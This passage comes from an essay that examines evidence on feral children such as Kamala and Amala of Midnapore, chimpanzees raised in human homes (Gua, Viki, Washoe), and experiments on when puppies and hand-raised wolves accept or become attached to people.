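This argument works only if the girls were ordinary children before the wolves took them. Zingg defended that assumption on three grounds. He thought it improbable that some thirty such children had all been disabled by chance, and he thought that a severely disabled child could not have survived alone in the wild. He also pointed out that many of the children, including Kamala, had partly recovered after some years with people. The first argument fails because chance is not the only other explanation. As Zingg conceded, parents are more likely to abandon a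 disabled child, and people would hardly call a child wild if it walked and talked normally. The second covers only children who lived alone, so it does not apply to two girls whom wolves had supposedly fed. Partial recovery is weak evidence too, since a disabled child can also learn some words and habits after years of care.

### What the critics established

Wayne Dennis, an American psychologist, replied to Zingg in the same journal in 1941. He argued that nobody knew what these children had been like before people found them, so nobody could say that isolation or animals had made them that way. His objection applies even if Singh reported the rescue truthfully, because finding two girls in a den does not show how long they had been there. Kamala was about six years older than Amala, so either the wolves adopted a human baby twice, years apart, or Kamala had spent much of her childhood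 somewhere else. However, Dennis had no new evidence from Midnapore, and his suggestion that such children were disabled from the start remained a conjecture.

William Ogburn, a retired American sociologist, went to Bengal in 1951 to look for witnesses, and published the results with the Indian anthropologist Nirmal Bose in 1959. They established that the girls had existed but found no proof that the girls had lived with wolves. Ogburn concluded that they had not, although a failure to find proof after thirty years is weak evidence either way.

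The psychologist Bruno Bettelheim went further in the same year. He accepted Ogburn's negative conclusion as settled and diagnosed Kamala, thirty years after her death, as autistic. According to *Wolf Girls and Mechanical Boys*, he compared her with "wild" children he had worked with, above all Anna, a Polish Jewish refugee who had spent her earliest years hiding from the Nazis in a dugout. His comparison showed that a child can behave much as Singh said Kamala did without any contact with wolves. But it could not show that Kamala was autistic, because he relied on Singh's diary for the diagnosis while rejecting Singh's account of where she came from. He also supposed that cold mothers caused autism, an idea later researchers have thoroughly discredited, and that the girls' parents had left them in the forest to die, for which he had no evidence. The anthropologist Margaret Mead nevertheless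 relied on him when she wrote in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* that such children had been abandoned for only weeks or months.

The Scottish writer Charles Maclean visited the area in 1975 and interviewed 41 people, 17 of whom had met the girls. Bankira Chaulia, a former resident of the orphanage, remembered that Kamala could walk, "but not very naturally", with her hands hanging crookedly. Maclean decided the story was probably true. Risan later obtained Maclean's field notes and found four interviews that support Singh's account of the capture, in addition to one that Ogburn and Bose had recorded. He considers these witnesses independent because they lived near the den, spoke no English, and could not have read the diary, which nobody had translated into an Indian language.

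The interviews are the best evidence in Singh's favour, but they don't settle the matter. Stories can spread by word of mouth, and the witnesses were recalling an event more than fifty years old. Even if they remembered it correctly, they could confirm only the capture, and no one claims to have seen a wolf feeding either girl.

Singh also gave conflicting accounts of the most important fact in the case, whether he took the girls from wolves or from a man. In 1926 *The Statesman*, a Calcutta newspaper, published an account in which he said that a man living in the jungle near Godamuri had given him the girls. In the version in Time's *Wolf Girls*, he went up the haunted path and found the den.

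In 2007 the French surgeon Serge Aroles published a book that called Singh's story a hoax to raise money for a nearly bankrupt orphanage. He argued that Singh wrote the diary after 1935, years after Kamala's death, and that the photographs of a girl on all fours show someone else. He diagnosed Kamala with Rett syndrome, a rare genetic disorder that mostly affects girls.

Aroles's claims about the photographs and the diagnosis are conjecture. Risan, who translated part of the book, was unimpressed. He reports that Aroles offers no forensic comparison of the photographs, and he thinks the girl in the diary and the girl in the 1926 newspaper look alike. Rett syndrome often leaves a child with a small head, which neither girl seems to have had. It also almost never runs in families, so finding two girls with it in one den would be a remarkable coincidence.

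Risan's article does not address the diary's dating. The published text suggests that Singh wrote at least some of it after the dates given. Under 20 February 1927, for example, he records that Kamala began singing words to herself and went on doing so "for some time", which he could not have known that day. This does not make the diary a forgery, since he could have worked from earlier notes, but it is not the daily record that psychologists thought they had.

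The existence of the two girls and Kamala's difficulty in walking and speaking are well supported. There is some evidence for the den, but only Singh's inference supports the claim that the girls lived with wolves for years.

### Three later cases

CARTA's *Douglas Candland* mentions 4,000 or more reports of feral children with some documentation. Skeptoid concludes that most of these children probably never spent significant time alone with animals. In three better-documented cases, the child grew up able to talk to investigators.

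Oxana Malaya, whose parents neglected her, spent much of her time with dogs in a Ukrainian village from the age of about three until the authorities removed her in 1991, when she was about eight. A podcast, Heart Starts Pounding's *Feral Children*, describes her eating scraps, lapping water from bowls and barking. It also says that she at first talked to the dogs as if they were other children, so she already had some speech. The British psychologist Lyn Fry tested her in 2006, when she was in her twenties, and judged her abilities to be roughly those of a six-year-old. Film crews have recorded her barking, but she also speaks. Her years with the dogs are known mostly from later accounts, and there were always people nearby.

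John Ssebunya ran away from home in Uganda as a small child. In about 1991, when he was perhaps six, villagers found him among vervet monkeys. Estimates of how long he had been with them range from months to about three years. Investigators including Candland, an American psychologist who has written a book on feral children, watched him with captive monkeys and found that he knew how to approach them. This supports the claim that he had spent time near monkeys, but it cannot show that they looked after him. He learned to speak and sang in a choir.

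Marcos Rodríguez Pantoja was about seven when his father sold him to a goatherd in the mountains of southern Spain. The goatherd soon died or disappeared, and the boy lived there largely alone until the Civil Guard brought him out in 1965, when he was 19. He says that a family of wolves accepted him. The anthropologist Gabriel Janer Manila interviewed him at length about ten years later and believed that Rodríguez had lived in isolation. Janer Manila was less sure about the wolves' affection and thought a lonely boy might have partly imagined it.

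### The missing comparison child

Even if someone had filmed the Midnapore den for six years and Singh had described Kamala accurately, no one could separate the effects of living with wolves from those of growing up without people. Like Sirocco, Kamala would have been raised with another species and without her own, and there is no comparison child of the same age and health who grew up without wolves or people.

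The closest available comparisons are in Zingg's list. The Wild Boy of Aveyron, whom hunters pulled out of a tree in France in 1799, showed no sign of having lived with animals, yet he never learned more than a few words. A child can therefore fail to learn to speak without having been raised by animals. He could walk and run upright, whereas Zingg reported that children raised by animals went on all fours. Contact with animals might explain that difference, but so might a physical disability, and there is no record of how any of these children moved before they were lost.

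At best, a genuine case could show that a child deprived of people will seek the company of animals and copy some of their habits, and that years of patient care can partly shift the preference back to humans. That would be evidence about social preference and perhaps attachment. To study self-classification, an investigator would need to ask the child, and long isolation from people destroys the ability to answer. Malaya, Ssebunya and Rodríguez Pantoja can answer, but all three lived with people before they lived with animals.

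## Chimpanzees raised as human children, since 1931

In 1931 the American psychologist Winthrop Kellogg and his wife Luella took a baby chimpanzee into their home, where they could compare it with their own son. There had been no comparison child for Kamala. *The Ape and the Child* (Kellogg and Kellogg, 1933) considered whether the wild children were disabled from birth or were normal children who had spent their most impressionable years learning to live like animals, so that their teachers came too late. Testing this would have meant leaving a normal baby in the wild, which the Kelloggs called "legally dangerous and morally outrageous", so they put an animal in a human home instead.

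Raising a chimpanzee as a human child could not settle whether a human child raised by wolves would become wolf-like. If the chimpanzee did not become human-like, a child among wolves might still become wolf-like, since humans may be more adaptable. If the chimpanzee did become human-like, that would make it more plausible that early surroundings can pull a young primate away from the habits of its species, but would not show that this had happened to Kamala. The Kelloggs wanted to see how human-like a chimpanzee could become in a human home, and did not expect it to become a human being.

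As in other cross-fostering studies, the researchers would attribute differences between ape and child to heredity. Any human habits the ape acquired would show that the home had influenced it and that its heredity was close enough to ours to allow them.

The Kelloggs thought that people who had kept apes at home before had spoiled the comparison with children by treating the apes as pets. A child kept in a cage at night, led on a chain and fed from a plate on the floor would pick up unchildlike habits too. The Kelloggs' ape would therefore wear clothes, drink from a bottle and ride in a pram. Nobody would drill it in tricks, and it would learn to use a spoon gradually at meals, as children do.

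### Gua and Donald

Gua, a female chimpanzee, was born in captivity in Cuba on 15 November 1930. She came to the Kelloggs from Yale University's ape research station in Florida after being forcibly separated from her mother. She was then seven and a half months old, and the Kelloggs' son Donald was ten months old. The two lived together for nine months, until 28 March 1932, while the Kelloggs tested both almost continuously.

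Gua was better than Donald at eating with a spoon, drinking from a glass, opening doors and giving warning when she needed the toilet. She learned to skip while holding on to an experimenter's trousers. She was also more obedient, and kissed people to be forgiven. Donald was better at imitating people and at exploring and handling objects, and he could attend to one thing for longer.

Some of Gua's lead came from her faster growth. Her weight rose by 89 per cent in 38 weeks, and Donald's by 19 per cent. The Kelloggs cited an estimate that a one-year-old ape is as mature as a child of at least two, so comparing the two by age favoured Gua. Faster growth alone does not explain how she learned to use a spoon.

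The Kelloggs also tested how much speech Gua and Donald understood. Gua gave a bark that meant "yes" when someone said "orange", whether as a question, gruffly or from another room. She did not give this bark for "grapefruit", so she was responding to the word and not to the tone of voice. By the end, she reacted to phrases containing 95 different words and Donald to phrases containing 107. The Kelloggs attached little importance to these totals, because Gua and Donald probably heard the longer phrases as single patterns of sound. In another test, they gave three unfamiliar objects invented names, calling a length of red hose a "reet", a piece of chain a "meub" and a canvas belt a "doax". After nearly a hundred trials with each object, neither Donald nor Gua picked the right one much more often than chance.

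Donald and Gua influenced each other. In November 1931, when his parents asked whether he wanted an orange, Donald answered by imitating Gua's food bark, and he did so more promptly and consistently than she did.

In their outline of the project, the Kelloggs wrote only that they ended the experiment and gradually got Gua used to life at the research station again. Time's *Babe & Ape* said they stopped because they had shown what they set out to show. People often suppose that they stopped because Donald was starting to behave like an ape. There is some indirect support for this, because the Kelloggs advised anyone who repeated the work to find a family with several children, all at least a year older than the ape, as they thought older children would be less inclined to copy it.

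At the end, the Kelloggs sorted Gua's behaviour by whether it depended on her human home. If they thought she could not have developed a behaviour without civilised surroundings, they attributed it to the home. This test partly guarantees its own result, since no chimpanzee can learn to use a spoon where there are no spoons. It shows that Gua had the capacity for many human habits, but not that the home changed her preferences or her sense of what she was.

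There is better evidence of attachment. Gua was clinging tightly to an experimenter 48 hours after leaving her mother. In late February 1932, when Winthrop was about to leave the house and told her to stay with her "mother", she usually ran to Luella and held her legs, often looking back at him and crying. The Kelloggs thought she was more dependent than Donald and more strongly attached to one person, but they were unsure whether her upbringing was the cause.

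The Kelloggs were cautious about drawing conclusions beyond the behaviour they observed. If a baby spills its milk and cries, they wrote, an observer who calls it disappointed is adding a feeling that was not observed. By that standard, Gua's clinging is evidence that she bonded with people, but not that she believed she was one of them.

### Viki's four words

The Kelloggs thought that anyone who repeated their experiment should start with an ape no more than a month old. Keith and Catherine Hayes got Viki when she was a few days old, and she lived in their home in Florida for six years.

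Keith and Catherine Hayes worked hard to teach Viki to talk, starting when she was five months old. At first they rewarded her just for making some sound on command, which took her another five months to do reliably. When she seemed to have trouble forming sounds, they shaped her mouth by hand. Mississippi State University's *Complete Index of Viki Tapes* lists a film of them teaching her the mouth movements for "mama" at 15 months and another of her saying it at 21 months. In the university's *Viki Says “Mama”*, she shapes her lips with her own fingers to say the word.

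Viki eventually learned four words, "mama", "papa", "cup" and "up". Accounts differ on how well she used them. Mississippi State University's *Viki says “Mama, Papa, and Cup”* claims that she learned to use her words appropriately for people and objects. A review chapter in *How Animals Communicate* describes them as often inaudible and wrongly applied. In one of the films, Viki puts a hand to her face and makes her "cup" sound when ice cream appears, apparently because the sound had earned her rewards before. This supports the chapter's account.

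Viki's poor speech is weak evidence about her mind. She hardly made a sound at the age when human infants babble, and later researchers concluded that a chimpanzee's vocal tract can barely produce the sounds of speech. She did very well in other respects. She copied people's actions on request at about two, solved a problem with a stick and a tunnel at three after watching two demonstrations, and could thread a needle and sew at five and a half. In The Spectator (1952), a reviewer of Catherine Hayes's book reported that Viki's general aptitudes compared well with those of children her age, and overwhelmingly well with those of a cage-bred ape. Keith Hayes later remarked that the only differences he and his wife could find between Viki and normal children were in language, according to Mississippi State University's *Language and Communication*. His remark is a recollection and can only apply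 to young children, since Viki died at about seven.

### Which pile Viki put herself in

The best-known evidence that an ape counted itself as human is a story about Viki sorting photographs. In the usual version, she had learned to separate pictures of people from pictures of animals, and she put her own photograph with the people and those of other chimpanzees, including her father Bokar, with the animals. Writers usually cite a 1971 chapter on Viki's mental abilities by Keith Hayes and the psychologist Henry Nissen. They seldom report how many photographs she sorted, how many mistakes she made, or whether she saw her own picture more than once, though the strength of the evidence depends on all three.

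If Viki had sorted at random, she would have had a 1 in 2 chance of putting her own picture with the people, a 1 in 4 chance of also putting her father's with the animals, and a 1 in 32 chance of also putting pictures of three more chimpanzees with the animals. She presumably did much better than chance on the other pictures, though, so guessing is not the main concern.

The main worry is that photographs of people differ from photographs of animals in many ways, and Viki could have sorted by any of them. The photographs that charmed the Spectator's reviewer showed her in nappies, T-shirts and a smocked dress. If the test picture looked like those, she could have put it with the people just by grouping clothed figures together. She may also have sorted by familiarity, by which individuals she liked, or by background, if people usually posed indoors and animals outdoors.

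An experimenter could have separated the main possibilities with a few more pictures, because the rules predict different piles:

| Photograph | Sorting by species, with herself as human | Sorting by familiarity | Sorting by clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viki without clothes | People | People | Animals |
| A strange chimpanzee in a dress | Animals | Animals | People |
| A chimpanzee playmate without clothes | Animals | People | Animals |
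| A strange person in clothes | People | Animals | People |

The person holding the photographs could also have influenced Viki's choice. The Hayeses knew which pile they would find more interesting, and Viki had spent years learning to please them, so a glance towards it could have been enough. They also had to decide what her choice meant. Putting a chimpanzee in the people pile would normally be a mistake, but an observer could record her placing her own picture there as either an error or a view about herself.

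Viki could probably recognise herself. According to Mississippi State University, she began to do so in a mirror at about a year old, and soon used it to groom and examine herself. Recognising herself in a still photograph is a different skill, but if she could also do that, the story may show that she grouped herself with the people she lived with. That would be closer to self-classification than anything seen in hatchlings or wild children, though the evidence would come from only one animal.

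### "Black cats" and "black bugs"

The Hayeses' trouble teaching Viki to speak persuaded the psychologists Allen and Beatrix Gardner to try American Sign Language instead. In June 1966 they took in Washoe, a chimpanzee who was ten months old, according to Friends of Washoe, and raised her in Nevada as if she were a deaf child. Because Washoe could sign, people could ask her what she thought another animal was, which had not been possible with Viki's four words.

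In *Chimpanzees' Use of Sign Language* (1993), Roger and Deborah Fouts, who worked with Washoe for decades, describe her move at age five to a primate institute in Oklahoma that held about 25 chimpanzees. She arrived sedated and woke in a cage. When she began to move, the chimpanzees next door banged and screamed at her. A human friend who had stayed with her asked in sign what they were, and Washoe called them "black cats" and "black bugs".

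When a friend asked Washoe what the unfamiliar chimpanzees were, she signed "black bug". The Foutses take this to mean that the chimpanzees "were not like her". They say that Washoe had absorbed the human idea that other animals are inferior, and that she chased cats out of her garden, flicked bugs away and banged on the car door at passing dogs. Her answer does suggest that she disliked the chimpanzees, but it isn't direct evidence of what she thought she was. If she had no sign for "chimpanzee", "black bug" may have been the best description available to her. She had also just woken from a sedative to large animals screaming at her, so fear would explain much of her reaction. The Foutses report the exchange as an anecdote, and nobody repeated the question under controlled conditions.

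They also write that she had never met another chimpanzee before that day. This cannot be quite right, since she was born in Africa in about 1965 and must have spent some time with her mother before people took her. She lived without other chimpanzees from the age of ten months to five years.

Washoe soon changed her mind and began to mother the young chimpanzees at the institute and defend the ones that others picked on. Once, when a newcomer she hardly knew fell into a moat, she jumped an electric fence, held on to a post and pulled the animal out. The Foutses conclude that she had accepted herself as a chimpanzee. The rescue is good evidence that she cared about the newcomer, but it doesn't show that she saw herself as a chimpanzee, since people also rescue dogs without thinking they are dogs.

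Washoe later adopted a ten-month-old chimpanzee, Loulis. People used only seven signs around him so that he could not learn the others from them, and he began copying a sign after eight days with her. Washoe, Loulis and three other chimpanzees, whom the Gardners had also raised, went on to sign to each other, mostly about play, other social matters and reassurance. Deborah Fouts filmed them by remote camera with no people present and found more than 200 such exchanges in fifteen hours. So an animal can keep the gestures of its foster species and use them with its own, the reverse of Sirocco directing kākāpō courtship at people.

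### Preferring pictures of people

Some experimenters have since let chimpanzees choose between photographs without first teaching them a correct choice. The chimpanzee gets a reward whichever picture it picks, so a consistent choice reflects preference, not training. *A Zoo-housed Chimpanzee's (Pan troglodytes) Responses to Potentially Arousing Stimuli* (Vonk and Vedder, 2013) cites two such studies by Masayuki Tanaka, from 2003 and 2007, in which captive chimpanzees preferred photographs of humans to photographs of their own species. A similar study in 2010 extended the result to gibbons. Kazuo Fujita's work on monkeys is closer to a cross-fostering experiment, since some macaques raised by another species may prefer pictures of that species to pictures of their own.

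Mother-reared infant chimpanzees preferred their own mother's face to another chimpanzee's, but showed no preference between familiar and unfamiliar humans. Vonk and Vedder suggest that a preference for humans may develop later, and perhaps only in chimpanzees not raised by their mothers.

Rearing may also affect how well a chimpanzee can tell faces apart. Julie Martin-Malivel and Kazunori Okada reported in 2007 that chimpanzees with more exposure to humans may be better at telling apart photographs of humans than photographs of chimpanzees. This could explain some of the preference, since faces that an animal can tell apart may be more interesting to look at, and keepers also bring food. Being able to tell human faces apart doesn't necessarily show that a chimpanzee classifies itself as human, since shepherds can also learn to tell their sheep apart.

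Vonk and Vedder studied Joe, a male chimpanzee of about 17 at a small zoo in Alabama. He came from the entertainment industry and had lived alone for at least ten years, apart from a two-year attempt to introduce him to a female and her son. Keepers never saw him mate with her, but he became aroused around women he knew. Vonk and Vedder rewarded him for choosing sexual images over aggressive ones on a touch screen. He was right 85 per cent of the time in the first session with pictures of humans, but was still at chance after 24 sessions with pictures of non-human apes.

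Vonk and Vedder then rewarded every choice. Joe preferred pictures of humans to pictures of other apes when both showed sex, but not when both showed aggression, so his preference for humans was not general, at least in photographs. His upbringing might explain the preference, but nobody knows how he was raised. Because he worked in entertainment as a juvenile, Vonk and Vedder think people probably hand-reared him. Years of living alone, with people as his only company, could have produced the same result, and he had worked with the researchers' touch screen for about four years.

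### Mirrors and company

In 1971 Gordon Gallup and his colleagues compared how chimpanzees raised in isolation and chimpanzees raised with others responded to mirrors. Those raised with others came to use the mirror to inspect themselves, while the isolated ones gave no sign of recognising their reflections. Gallup took this as support for an old idea in sociology, that individuals learn to see themselves from how others see them.

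Viki died 16 years before Gallup published his mirror test, so she never took it. Her self-inspection suggests that the company a chimpanzee needs for self-recognition can be of another species, since hers was mostly human. If human and chimpanzee company both lead to self-recognition, passing the test shows only that a chimpanzee had company, not which species it came from.

A better test of self-classification would show a home-raised chimpanzee the four photographs in the table above, with an experimenter who could not see them. Hardly any home-raised chimpanzees are left to test. National Geographic's *Meet Tatu and Loulis* calls its two subjects the last of the "talking" chimpanzees, and Loulis learned his signs from other chimpanzees.

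## When puppies and wolf cubs can still take to humans, since 1961

Unlike the Kelloggs and the Hayeses, experimenters who worked with dogs could raise littermates in different ways. Daniel Freedman, John King and Orville Elliot, of the Jackson Laboratory in Maine, used litters to find out how early a puppy must meet people to accept them as companions, a process called socialization.

### Puppies in a fenced field

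Freedman, King and Elliot put each litter, with its mother, in a fenced one-acre field when the puppies were two weeks old. At two, three, five, seven or nine weeks of age, some of the puppies spent a week indoors, where people played with them, and then went back to the field. Control puppies stayed outside, untouched, until they were 14 weeks old.

According to *Critical period in the social development of dogs* (1961), puppies became more and more likely to withdraw from people after five weeks of age. Puppies that had no contact with people before 14 weeks withdrew so intensely that nobody could form a normal relationship with them.

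Unlike Sirocco or Gua, these puppies grew up with their own species. The experiment gave them human company and separated them from other dogs for only a week, so a dog evidently does not need to grow up apart from other dogs to accept people.

The design does not fully separate the age at which a puppy met people from the time it then spent without them. A puppy handled at three weeks spent ten weeks back in the field before it was 14 weeks old, while one handled at nine weeks spent four. If the first puppy was shyer at the end, it might have been too immature to learn much from its week indoors, or it might have forgotten what it learned. The experiment is therefore better evidence about when the period closes than about when it opens.

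### Three to twelve weeks

The field experiment was part of a twenty-year research programme on dogs that John Paul Scott and John Fuller led at the laboratory. Their *Genetics and the Social Behaviour of the Dog* (1965) compared five breeds and divided a puppy's development into stages that veterinarians still use. According to the 2022 review *Canine Socialisation*, the commonly accepted period for socialization runs from three to about twelve weeks of age.

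The period when a puppy can take to humans begins once it can perceive those around it. Newborn puppies cannot see or hear, but from about three weeks they play and run about with their littermates. The period ends as the puppy grows more fearful. Scott and Fuller found that five-week-old puppies reacted with strong fear to loud noises and unfamiliar places, and only gradually learned which were harmless. A puppy that meets people in the early weeks can get used to them before this fear is strong enough to keep it away.

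Bateson's account of chicks suggests a different reason why the period closes. The puppies in the field had spent weeks learning what their mother and littermates were like, and this may have made people seem strange. If so, puppies with little to learn from should stay open to new companions for longer, as chicks reared in diffuse light did. The older experiments on deprived puppies give this idea little support. Dogs raised in restricted conditions were less friendly to people and coped badly with other dogs. But the experimenters mostly studied the dogs' later behaviour, which does not show when the period had closed. Nobody is likely to repeat these experiments, because such deprivation does puppies lasting harm.

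People may be able to reduce this fear even after the 14-week limit. In *Wolf socialization* (1967), Woolpy and Ginsburg followed wolves as they went from fearing people to being friendly with them. Young cubs responded well to almost any kind of human contact. Older cubs and juveniles needed much more time, and adults needed special techniques, but they found no age after which socialization was impossible. If an adult wolf can learn to accept people, a 14-week-old dog probably can too, so the limit in the field experiment may mark the age at which ordinary friendliness stops working.

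The ages also vary from dog to dog. According to the Merck Veterinary Manual, genes and environment affect when each stage starts and how long it lasts, so owners should not treat the ages as absolute. In 2015 Morrow and colleagues reported that the age at which puppies begin to show fear differs between breeds. This fits with the work of Scott and Fuller, who compared breeds and crossed basenjis with cocker spaniels, and found that heredity affected almost every trait they tested. A puppy from a breed that becomes fearful early may have less time to get used to people than the standard ages imply.

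During the COVID-19 lockdowns, many puppies met hardly anyone outside their own household, which created a rough natural experiment. *Puppies Raised during the COVID-19 Lockdown Showed Fearful and Aggressive Behaviors*, an Italian survey, found a trend towards fear of people among these dogs as adults. The evidence is weak, but it suggests that a puppy can get on with its owners without accepting people in general.

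### How people raise wolf cubs

Domestication might have made dogs unusually ready to accept people, or it might only have made them easier to raise. Wolf cubs can help separate these possibilities because a person can raise them much as they would puppies.

Wolves start to explore sooner than dogs, however, according to Wirobski, Range and colleagues (2025) in *Trainability, persuasion, or coercion*, who cite work by the biologist Kathryn Lord. In both species, smell works by about two weeks, hearing by four and sight by six. Yet a two-week-old wolf cub can already walk about and climb while still blind and deaf, whereas a puppy of that age can barely stand. This may be why people who want tame wolves take the cubs so young.

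The most intensive programme was in Budapest, where researchers took cubs from their mothers at four to six days old. Each cub lived at home with its own foster parent, who spent 22 to 24 hours a day with it. The foster parents carried the cubs in pouches to work, to school and on public transport, and later walked them on a leash. The cubs met others of their age two or three times a week. At two to four months they moved to an animal park, where the foster parents visited them two or three days a week. *Differences in greeting behaviour towards humans with varying levels of familiarity* (Ujfalussy, Kurys and colleagues, 2017) describes the whole procedure. *Comparing the tractability of young hand-raised wolves (Canis lupus) and dogs* explains that puppies in the same project had a similar upbringing.

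Other programmes keep littermates together. At the Wolf Science Center in Austria, cubs are separated from their mothers at about ten days old and live with people and other cubs day and night until they join a pack at four or five months. Many of these programmes draw on the methods that Erich Klinghammer and Patricia Goodmann developed at Wolf Park in Indiana. One of their rules is to avoid contests with the animal. Their wolves worked willingly for the right reward, but acted more independently than dogs and sometimes challenged their handlers.

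The German biologist Erik Zimen raised wolves, poodles and crosses of the two, some by hand and some with their mothers. All his wolf cubs fled from people at first. Zimen (1987) wrote that almost any puppy of the same age would prefer a human companion to its own kind within hours of first being alone with a person. He had hoped to use the animals' approach and flight to work out the genetics of domestication, but gave up the plan as too ambitious because their upbringing affected their behavior so strongly.

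His comparison still shows that a few hours of human company could socialise a puppy, whereas a wolf cub needed days and nights of care from infancy. Early removal may not always be essential, though. John Fentress took in a single wolf cub at four weeks, and it stayed on close terms with people for more than three years.

### The dispute over attachment

The Budapest cubs had as good a chance as any wolves of becoming attached to a person. In 2005 József Topál and colleagues tested them at 16 weeks with a version of Ainsworth's Strange Situation, in which a caregiver and a stranger take turns with the animal in a room. For comparison they tested 11 hand-raised mongrel puppies and 11 pet puppies of various breeds. When their owners left, the puppies tried to follow and stood by the door. They also played more with their owners than with the stranger and greeted them more warmly. The wolves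 treated their foster parents and the stranger alike.

Topál and colleagues concluded that dogs' ability to become attached to humans evolved after domestication began. They suggested that wild wolves do not need a strong bond with their mother after six to eight weeks, and so have no such bond to transfer to a human.

Nathaniel Hall and colleagues (2015) found that younger wolf cubs, at three, five and seven weeks old, greeted their caregiver more warmly than a stranger after spending time alone. This does not contradict Topál's findings, since many young mammals prefer whoever feeds them until they are weaned.

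Ujfalussy and colleagues retested wolves from the Budapest project when the animals were older. People visited the wolves in their yard, and each visitor stood still for five seconds before calling to them. At six months old, tested in groups of four, the wolves spent more time near their foster parents than near anyone else and wagged their tails at them more. So wolves that had shown no preference in the Strange Situation at four months old could tell their foster parents from other people. They may have cared who was there without needing that person for comfort.

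Nine of the wolves took the test again, alone, at one or two years old. They still preferred their foster parents to strangers, but no longer clearly preferred them to other people they knew well. By Ainsworth's criterion, this looks more like a preference for familiar people than attachment to one person.

### A walk in the forest and a room in Sweden

In *Adult, intensively socialized wolves show features of attachment behaviour to their handler*, Lenkei, Újváry and colleagues (2020) tested adult wolves outdoors instead of in a room. A handler and an unfamiliar woman stood beside the wolf in an unfamiliar forest, and one of them held its leash. After 30 seconds the person without the leash said goodbye, walked 50 metres and disappeared behind the trees for three minutes. The two swapped roles in a second trial. The researchers analysed ten wolves, all over 18 months old, and did the same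 test with nine family dogs and their owners next to a university building.

When the handler left, both species pulled towards her more often and looked for longer at where she had gone than when the stranger left. They also moved about, panted and whined more. When the handler stayed, they explored more. Most of the wolves had been raised by someone else, so they seem to have formed these bonds after the age at which Topál tested his.

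One objection is that the wolves feared being left with a stranger and did not miss the handler. Lenkei and colleagues answer that the wolves pulled towards the handler's hiding place, whereas a frightened animal trying to escape would have pulled in other directions. The reply is reasonable, but the wolves were never left alone, so the test cannot fully rule out fear. Gácsi, Miklósi and Topál (2023), in *Comment on “Human‐directed attachment behaviour in wolves suggests standing ancestral variation”*, add that nobody let the wolves off the leash to see whether they would follow the handler or just go for a walk.

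In *Human‐directed attachment behavior in wolves suggests standing ancestral variation* (2022), Hansen Wheat, Larsson and colleagues described the closest repetition of Topál's experiment, which they ran at a Stockholm University field station. They raised ten wolves and 12 Alaskan huskies in the same way from ten days old. Four or five caregivers stayed with the animals day and night for the first two months, then gradually spent less time there. At 23 weeks, each animal went through seven two-minute episodes involving a stranger and the woman who had spent the most time with it.

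Wolves and dogs both greeted the familiar woman more warmly, followed her more, had more physical contact with her and explored more when she was there. The researchers found no difference between the species in greeting, contact or exploration. But the wolves followed the stranger much more than the dogs did, so the dogs distinguished more sharply between the two in whom they followed.

The strongest evidence that the familiar woman comforted the wolves is their pacing, a sign of stress. They paced most when the stranger came in after they had been alone, and least in the next episode, when the familiar woman returned, so they cannot simply have been settling down as the test went on.

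Gácsi, Miklósi and Topál, who had all worked on the 2005 experiment, were not convinced. They argued that the Strange Situation works only if an unfamiliar room makes the animal uneasy, and these animals knew the room. They also objected that one woman had served as the familiar person for every animal, when each should have had its own caregiver. The wolves crouched and tucked their tails when the stranger came in, so they might have preferred the familiar woman just because the stranger frightened them. Finally, they said the wolves paced no less when both people were in the room than when the stranger was there alone, as they should have if the familiar woman had made them feel safe.

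In their reply, *Commentary by Gácsi et al. (2023) highlights general misconceptions* (2023), Hansen Wheat, Larsson and colleagues point out that the pacing shows the wolves were uneasy even in a familiar room, whereas Topál's team had not measured stress. They add that Topál's wolves had moved to the animal park up to two months before their test, while the dogs still lived with their caregivers. They also consider it unethical to raise a wolf alone with one person, which an exclusive bond would require.

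The main differences between the experiments are as follows.

| Experiment | Age of wolves | Rearing | Test | Did wolves favour the familiar person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topál and colleagues (2005) | 16 weeks | One foster parent each, then an animal park | Strange Situation, unfamiliar place | No |
| Hall and colleagues (2015) | 3 to 7 weeks | With littermates | Modified Strange Situation | Yes, in greeting |
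| Ujfalussy and colleagues | 6 to 24 months | As in Topál's experiment | Visitors to the home yard | Yes |
| Lenkei and colleagues | Over 18 months | Mostly raised individually | Separation on a leash, unfamiliar forest | Yes |
| Hansen Wheat and colleagues | 23 weeks | Litters with a team of caregivers | Strange Situation, familiar room | Yes |

The type of test probably matters more than the wolves' age or the move to the animal park. A greeting shows whom an animal likes, while the Strange Situation is meant to show whom it depends on. Age alone does not explain the pattern, since wolves both younger and older than Topál's favoured the familiar person. The move might explain his result, but his wolves still saw their foster parents every week and clearly preferred them two months later.

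Four of the five experiments now support the claim that hand-raised wolves prefer a familiar person to a stranger, but the two sides disagree about whether this amounts to attachment. Hansen Wheat and colleagues argue that a few wolves are enough to refute the claim that only dogs can become attached to humans. That is right if the wolves were attached, but their experiment compared one familiar person with one stranger, and attachment requires the animal to prefer one familiar person to another. Lenkei and colleagues cite evidence that dogs under stress prefer their owner to another familiar person, but nobody has shown the same in wolves.

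### Strangers, restraint and adulthood

Puppies and wolf cubs differ most clearly in how they react to strangers. Hannah Salomons and colleagues (2021) compared 44 puppies with 37 wolf cubs, aged five to 18 weeks. The cubs had grown up with almost constant human care, while the puppies had stayed with their mothers and littermates and had less contact with people. The puppies were nevertheless far more likely to approach a stranger. They were also better at using a person's pointing or gaze to find hidden food, although the cubs did just as well on tests of memory and self-control. Hansen Wheat and colleagues note that some of the cubs were too frightened of strangers to take part in the tests that involved one.

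Rearing cannot explain this result, since it favoured the wolves. But the puppies came from a programme that breeds assistance dogs, which may have been bred to be friendlier than most.

Klinghammer and Goodmann had already seen that hand-raised wolves do not extend their trust in the people they know to strangers. Gácsi and colleagues think the fear in the Swedish wolves may be a sign of poor socialization. But those wolves had met groups of up to 15 strangers before the test, and the Budapest wolves also crouched to strangers when they met them alone. (They were curious too, and approached someone on a first visit more than on a second.)

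Wolves with some dog ancestry are less fearful, which suggests that genes contribute to the difference. *A first exploratory comparison of the behaviour of wolves (Canis lupus)* tested 14 captive wolves without dog ancestry and 11 with it, and those without it were warier of unfamiliar people and more aggressive towards them. Tagliarini and Temrin found wolf-dog hybrids to be as social as the breeds they came from, but more fearful. Sociability and fear may therefore be partly separate, so an animal could enjoy human company and still fear most people.

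Wirobski and colleagues tested 18 wolves and 37 dogs at the Wolf Science Center. At three to eight weeks old, the wolves came when called as readily as the dogs. They also sat on command as quickly, and the researchers found no difference in how the two species took to brushing or a muzzle. Earlier tests in Budapest found wolves slower than dogs to come when called at 16 and 24 weeks, but those animals had to leave their companions to do so.

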